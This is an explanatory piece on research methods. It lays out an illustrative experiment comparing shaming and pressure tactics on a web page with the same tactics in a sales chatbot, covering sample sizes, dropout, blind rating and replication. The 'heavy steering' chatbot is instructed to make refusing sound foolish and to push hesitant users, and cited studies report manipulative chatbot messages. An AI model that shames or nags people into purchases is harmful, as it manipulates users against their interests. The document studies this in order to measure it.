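A single experiment could test whether a tactic works better on a web page or in a conversation by presenting the same paid offer in both formats. The design below is an illustration, not a published study.

### The offer and the five groups

Researchers recruit American adults for a 12-minute survey about how they store their photos. Each person earns $3 for the survey and gets a separate budget of $12. Near the end of the survey, they see an offer for a real online backup plan, which the researchers buy from an ordinary provider. The plan costs $4 a month for up to three months. The charges come out of the budget, and participants receive whatever they don't spend, so they have a real financial stake without risking their own money.

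The researchers first need a pilot to set the backup plan's price, because a plan that nearly everyone accepts or refuses would be uninformative. When Salvi and colleagues piloted their choice between a book and cash, almost everyone took the cash when it was $2. At $1, about 35 percent kept the book, which left room for that rate to rise or fall.

A computer then assigns each person to one of five groups. The acceptance rates here are invented:

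| Group | What people see | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain page | A description of the plan and its price | 12% |
| Shaming page | The same page, plus the line "Choose 'Decline' if you don't mind losing your photos" | 17% |
| Neutral chatbot | A chatbot that gives the same facts, answers questions and asks for a decision | 14% |
| Light steering | The same chatbot, instructed to use the page's shaming line once, word for word | 22% |
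| Heavy steering | A chatbot instructed to make refusing sound foolish in its own words, and to try again whenever the person hesitates | 30% |

All five groups have the same plain "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, which work from the start. There is no minimum number of messages, because a minimum would make refusing slower in the chat than on the page, which is obstruction. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, made people exchange at least five messages with their chatbot. The shaming line is above the buttons rather than on one of them, because a chatbot can repeat a line of text but can't make people click it. The chatbots get a fact sheet with the same contents as the page and are told to add nothing to it.

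| What the researchers want to measure | Comparison | Result with the invented rates |
|---|---|---|
| The medium | Neutral chatbot minus plain page | 14 − 12 = 2 points |
| The tactic on a page | Shaming page minus plain page | 17 − 12 = 5 points |
| The tactic in a conversation | Light steering minus neutral chatbot | 22 − 14 = 8 points |
| The interaction: how much more the tactic adds in a conversation than on a page | The tactic's effect in a conversation minus its effect on a page | 8 − 5 = 3 points |
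| Heavier pressure | Heavy steering minus light steering | 30 − 22 = 8 points |

The effect of the medium includes everything that comes with a conversation, such as the extra time people spend on the offer and the chance to ask questions. The effect of heavier pressure also combines several things, because the heavy chatbot nags people as well as shaming them, and it words its own messages.

### Six outcomes, from the first click to full disclosure

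| Outcome | When | What the researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | During the survey | Whether the person clicks "Accept" |
| Payment | On the next page | Whether the person approves the first $4 and the later monthly charges |
| Remembered choice | End of the survey | Whether the person says they subscribed, and at what price |
| Cancellation when leaving is easy | First 30 days | Whether someone who tries to cancel, and can do so in one click, leaves |
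| Cancellation when the page or chatbot resists | First 30 days | Whether someone who tries to cancel, and first has to refuse two pleas to stay, leaves |
| Reversal | Day 30 | Whether the person changes their mind about keeping the plan after learning what the experiment was about |

The payment page is the same for everyone and contains no dark pattern. The computer assigns each person an easy or hard cancellation process only when they first try to cancel. In the hard version, a web page obstructs people from the page groups, and a chatbot obstructs people from the chat groups. Because nobody knows beforehand which version they will get, the people who get the easy and hard versions should be similar. This design misses anyone who never tries to cancel because they expect trouble.

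On day 30, every remaining subscriber chooses whether to keep the plan for the other two months or stop and take the $8, with neither option preselected. The researchers then explain the experiment and let them choose again. Asking twice separates people who already wanted to leave from people who leave because of what they have just learned.

Every subscriber should get their first $4 back, whether they stay or leave. If only those who left got the refund, the researchers would be paying people to leave.

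The researchers should cancel the plans of anyone who doesn't reply, pay them what they are owed and report them as a separate group. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out that participants who close the browser miss the debriefing and the chance to withdraw their data. The researchers should therefore send the debriefing through the recruitment site to everyone they assigned to a group, including people who left mid-chat.

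### How many people each group needs

Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the rates the researchers expect. z₁ is 1.96 for a 5 percent significance level, which means that if there is no real difference, the researchers will wrongly find one 5 percent of the time. z₂ is 0.84 for 80 percent power, which means that if the real difference is as large as expected, they will detect it 80 percent of the time. With these values, the first term is about 7.85.

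Take the rates from Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment, 11.3 percent for the plain offer and 25.8 percent for the mild screens. The term in square brackets is 0.100 + 0.191 = 0.292 (before rounding the parts), and the squared difference is 0.145² = 0.0210. That gives 7.85 × 0.292 / 0.0210, or 109 people per group. Smaller effects take many more:

| Effect to detect | Rates | People per group |
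|---|---|---|
| Mild screens in the first subscription experiment | 11.3% and 25.8% | 109 |
| Confirmshaming in the 2020 experiment | 14.8% and 19.6% | 967 |
| Confirmshaming at the BeanStocks payment step | 7.9% and 11.3% | 1,175 |

*Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) uses a slightly different formula, which gives 112, 970 and 1,178. The choice of formula matters much less than the guess about the size of the effect. If shaming raised payments by 2.4 percentage points instead of 3.4, each group would need about 2,250 people. The BeanStocks estimate is uncertain, so the researchers should treat 1,175 as a minimum.

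Five groups of 1,175 come to 5,875 people. At $15 each, the survey payments and budgets would cost about $88,000. This sample is large enough for one main comparison, which the researchers should name in advance. To test all five comparisons in the earlier table, they could lower the significance level to 1 percent for each, which would keep the risk of any false alarm at or below 5 percent. They would then need about 1,750 people per group to detect the same 3.4-point difference.

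### Why the interaction is expensive

The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it contains the chance variation of four groups instead of two. Suppose shaming raises acceptance by 4.8 points on a page, from 14.8 to 19.6 percent, and by 9.6 points in a conversation. The interaction is then 4.8 points, the same size as the effect on the page, but detecting it would take about 2,000 people per group instead of 967. If shaming raised acceptance by only 7.2 points in a conversation, the interaction would be 2.4 points and each group would need about 7,900 people.

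Data Colada, a blog about research methods, reaches similar figures for a follow-up study that tests whether a new condition weakens a known effect. Such a study needs at least twice as many people per group as the original if the condition removes the effect completely, and four times as many if it removes 70 percent. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives a higher figure because it compares the interaction with an average effect across all four groups, which is easier to measure than the effect in one pair of groups.

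With 1,175 people per group, the design could reliably detect an interaction in acceptance of about 6 points. It would show whether shaming is more than twice as effective in a conversation as on a page, but could easily miss a modest advantage. A statistically significant effect in the chat but not on the page wouldn't be enough to show that the medium matters. The two effects could be 5 points and 4 points, with only the first statistically significant. Data Colada calls this inference bad reasoning and a common reason studies appear to find interactions.

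### How few people would cancel

Suppose 1,000 people see the plain page and 79 of them pay, while another 1,000 see the shaming page and 113 pay, as at the BeanStocks payment step. Suppose also that 40 of the 79 don't really want the plan, and that the 34 extra payers on the shaming page don't want it either. The plain page then produces 40 unwilling subscribers and the shaming page produces 74.

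If they all had the 15 percent monthly chance of cancelling that the newspaper study estimated for inert subscribers, 6 people would cancel in the first group and 11 in the second. The researchers would need about 5,300 people per group to detect a difference that small. If half of them cancelled promptly and the rest were inert, 23 and 43 would cancel, and the researchers would need about 1,250 people per group.

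The choice on day 30 is much more informative because inertia can't hide anyone's preference. If nobody cancelled earlier and everyone answered, 40 people in one group and 74 in the other would choose to stop. About 730 people per group would be enough to detect that difference. In practice, some would not answer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports that 448 of the 789 participants in its first experiment took part when surveyed again two months later. The money still owed to subscribers should bring more of them back, especially if they collect it on the page where they make the choice.

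The small number of cancellations also limits what the experiment can show about resistance. Suppose 90 percent of people who try to cancel through the easy exit succeed, compared with 70 percent through the exit with resistance. Detecting that difference would take about 59 attempts at each exit, or 118 in all. The five groups together might produce about 35 to 250 attempts, depending on how many subscribers are inert. That might be enough to show that resistance stops some people from cancelling, but probably not to show whether a chatbot or a page stops more of them.

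### Keeping everyone in the analysis

Some people will leave during the conversation, and the researchers have to count them in the group they were assigned to. Suppose 1,000 people are assigned to the neutral chatbot and 1,000 to the heavy one. In each group 200 accept, but 20 people leave the neutral chatbot and 150 leave the heavy one. If the researchers drop the people who left, the acceptance rates become 200 out of 980 (20.4 percent) and 200 out of 850 (23.5 percent). The heavy chatbot would appear to have raised acceptance by about 3 percentage points, although it had only driven more people away.

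Zhou and Fishbach ran into an extreme case of uneven dropout, according to Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*. They asked some participants to justify their views on gun control in writing, and 36 percent of them quit, while nobody quit the group that didn't have to write. Most of those who quit opposed gun control, so writing seemed to make people more supportive of it.

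Chatbot experiments have the same problem. Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue against people's conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024. In that group, 32 people dropped out, compared with three in a group half the size that chatted about cats and dogs, and none in another that read a list of facts. In a second experiment, after the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025, 28 people dropped out of the persuasion group and 12 out of the neutral chat group. Those are similar proportions of each group, so some people may simply dislike long chats.

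Costello and colleagues kept these people in the analysis and assumed that their beliefs hadn't changed. The equivalent assumption is easier to defend for a subscription, because someone who leaves before approving the payment has bought nothing. The researchers therefore know who accepted and who paid, and are missing only the remembered choice for people who left. They can bound the resulting error as Lo and colleagues describe.

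The same rule applies when a chatbot makes a mistake. In 34 conversations in the second experiment, the model told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Costello and colleagues kept those conversations in the analysis because removing them could have made the groups unequal. Likewise, if a heavy chatbot fails to shame someone, that person should still be counted in the heavy group.

Keeping people from quitting also helps. *The Online Laboratory* (2010) recommends an opening phase that is the same for everyone and gives people a reason to stay. In this design, that phase is the photo survey. The computer should assign groups only after the survey questions and all attention checks. The researchers should also collect people's ages and incomes themselves at the start. In the experiment reported in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 91 of 840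 people quit, more of them in some groups than in others. Of the 91, 86 withdrew through Prolific, which then hid their demographic details, so those details could not be used to narrow the possible error.

### Scoring the conversations blind

Raters measure the delivered pressure by reading the chatbot's messages and marking whether each one makes refusing sound foolish or shameful, repeats the request after a refusal, or adds a fact that isn't on the fact sheet. The raters shouldn't know which group a message came from, because they might see shaming in an ordinary sentence if they expected it. They also shouldn't know whether the person bought the plan, since a successful message can look pushier in hindsight.

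The procedure Poonsiriwong and colleagues used would work here. They drew the same number of messages at random from each group and showed raters only the chatbot's message and the user message before it, in a different random order for each rater. The raters didn't know which group a message came from or what the participant chose next. In a sales chat, this would be enough to judge shaming but not nagging, which depends on earlier messages. Raters could judge nagging in a second round, with each conversation cut off before the final decision. Blinding would still be imperfect, because raters may recognize a heavy chatbot by its tone.

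Two raters should score the same messages so that the researchers can check how much the scores depend on the rater. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' raters judged whether each of 150 messages contained a dark pattern, and they agreed on 90.7 percent. Each rater marked 47 messages as containing one, and two people marking 47 at random would agree on about 57 percent of the messages. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible: (90.7 − 57) / (100 − 57) = 0.78. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

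The three chat groups would produce about 3,500 conversations, too many for people to read closely. Language models could score them all, as in the bookshop experiment, if their scores matched human scores on a sample. The researchers shouldn't rely on conversations with simulated customers to predict how much the chatbot would pressure real ones, because Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative messages in simulated conversations than in real ones.

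The scores would help explain the main result. If the heavy chatbot shamed people no more often than the light one, similar acceptance rates would not show whether heavier shaming works. If it shamed them three times as often and the rates were similar, the extra shaming probably did little to increase acceptance. The main comparison should still be between the randomly assigned groups.

### Repeating the experiment with a new model

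The model that sells the subscription may be out of date before the results appear. Salvi and colleagues ran their bookshop experiment in January and February 2026, and by the time they analysed the transcripts, they were using newer versions of three of their five models.

An effect can survive a change of model. Costello and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Compared with the chat about cats and dogs, the persuading chatbots lowered people's belief in their own conspiracy theory by 7.0 points on a 100-point scale in 2024 and by 7.5 points in 2025. But the event was different too, so a harder subject might have offset the effect of a stronger model.

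To separate these causes, a team repeating the subscription experiment should randomly assign people to the old model or the new one in the same week. The old model must still be available for this. Companies can withdraw models they host, but researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it years later. They should also save the instructions, settings and transcripts. The two page groups are useful because another team can copy them exactly. If people buy as many plans from the plain page as before but more from the neutral chatbot, the new model is a likelier explanation than a change in the participants.

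Using several models from the start would show only roughly whether a result depends on one of them. If a chat group of 1,175 people were split among three models, each model would get about 392 people. The margin of error on the difference in payment rates between two models would then be about 4 percentage points, which is larger than the effect the experiment was designed to detect.

### What a larger sample can't fix

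The participants take surveys for money. They may be used to odd offers, and they may spend a budget they are given more freely than their own wages. These habits affect all five groups, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the rates. Even the differences may not apply elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues found that outcomes in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

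Each participant also talks to the chatbot only once, for a few minutes. Salvi and colleagues note that repeated conversations could build trust and make a chatbot more persuasive, or make people suspicious of it. The researchers could have the same chatbot offer the plan again a month later to everyone who hadn't bought it, but participants would still have much less experience with it than people have with an assistant they use every day.

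The effect may also depend on the product the researchers chose. A warning about lost photos suits a backup plan but not a newspaper subscription, where a different line might work better or worse. A real company could offer each customer whatever they seemed most likely to buy, try hundreds of sales pitches and keep the ones that sold best. An experiment with one product and one shaming line may therefore underestimate the effect a determined seller would achieve.
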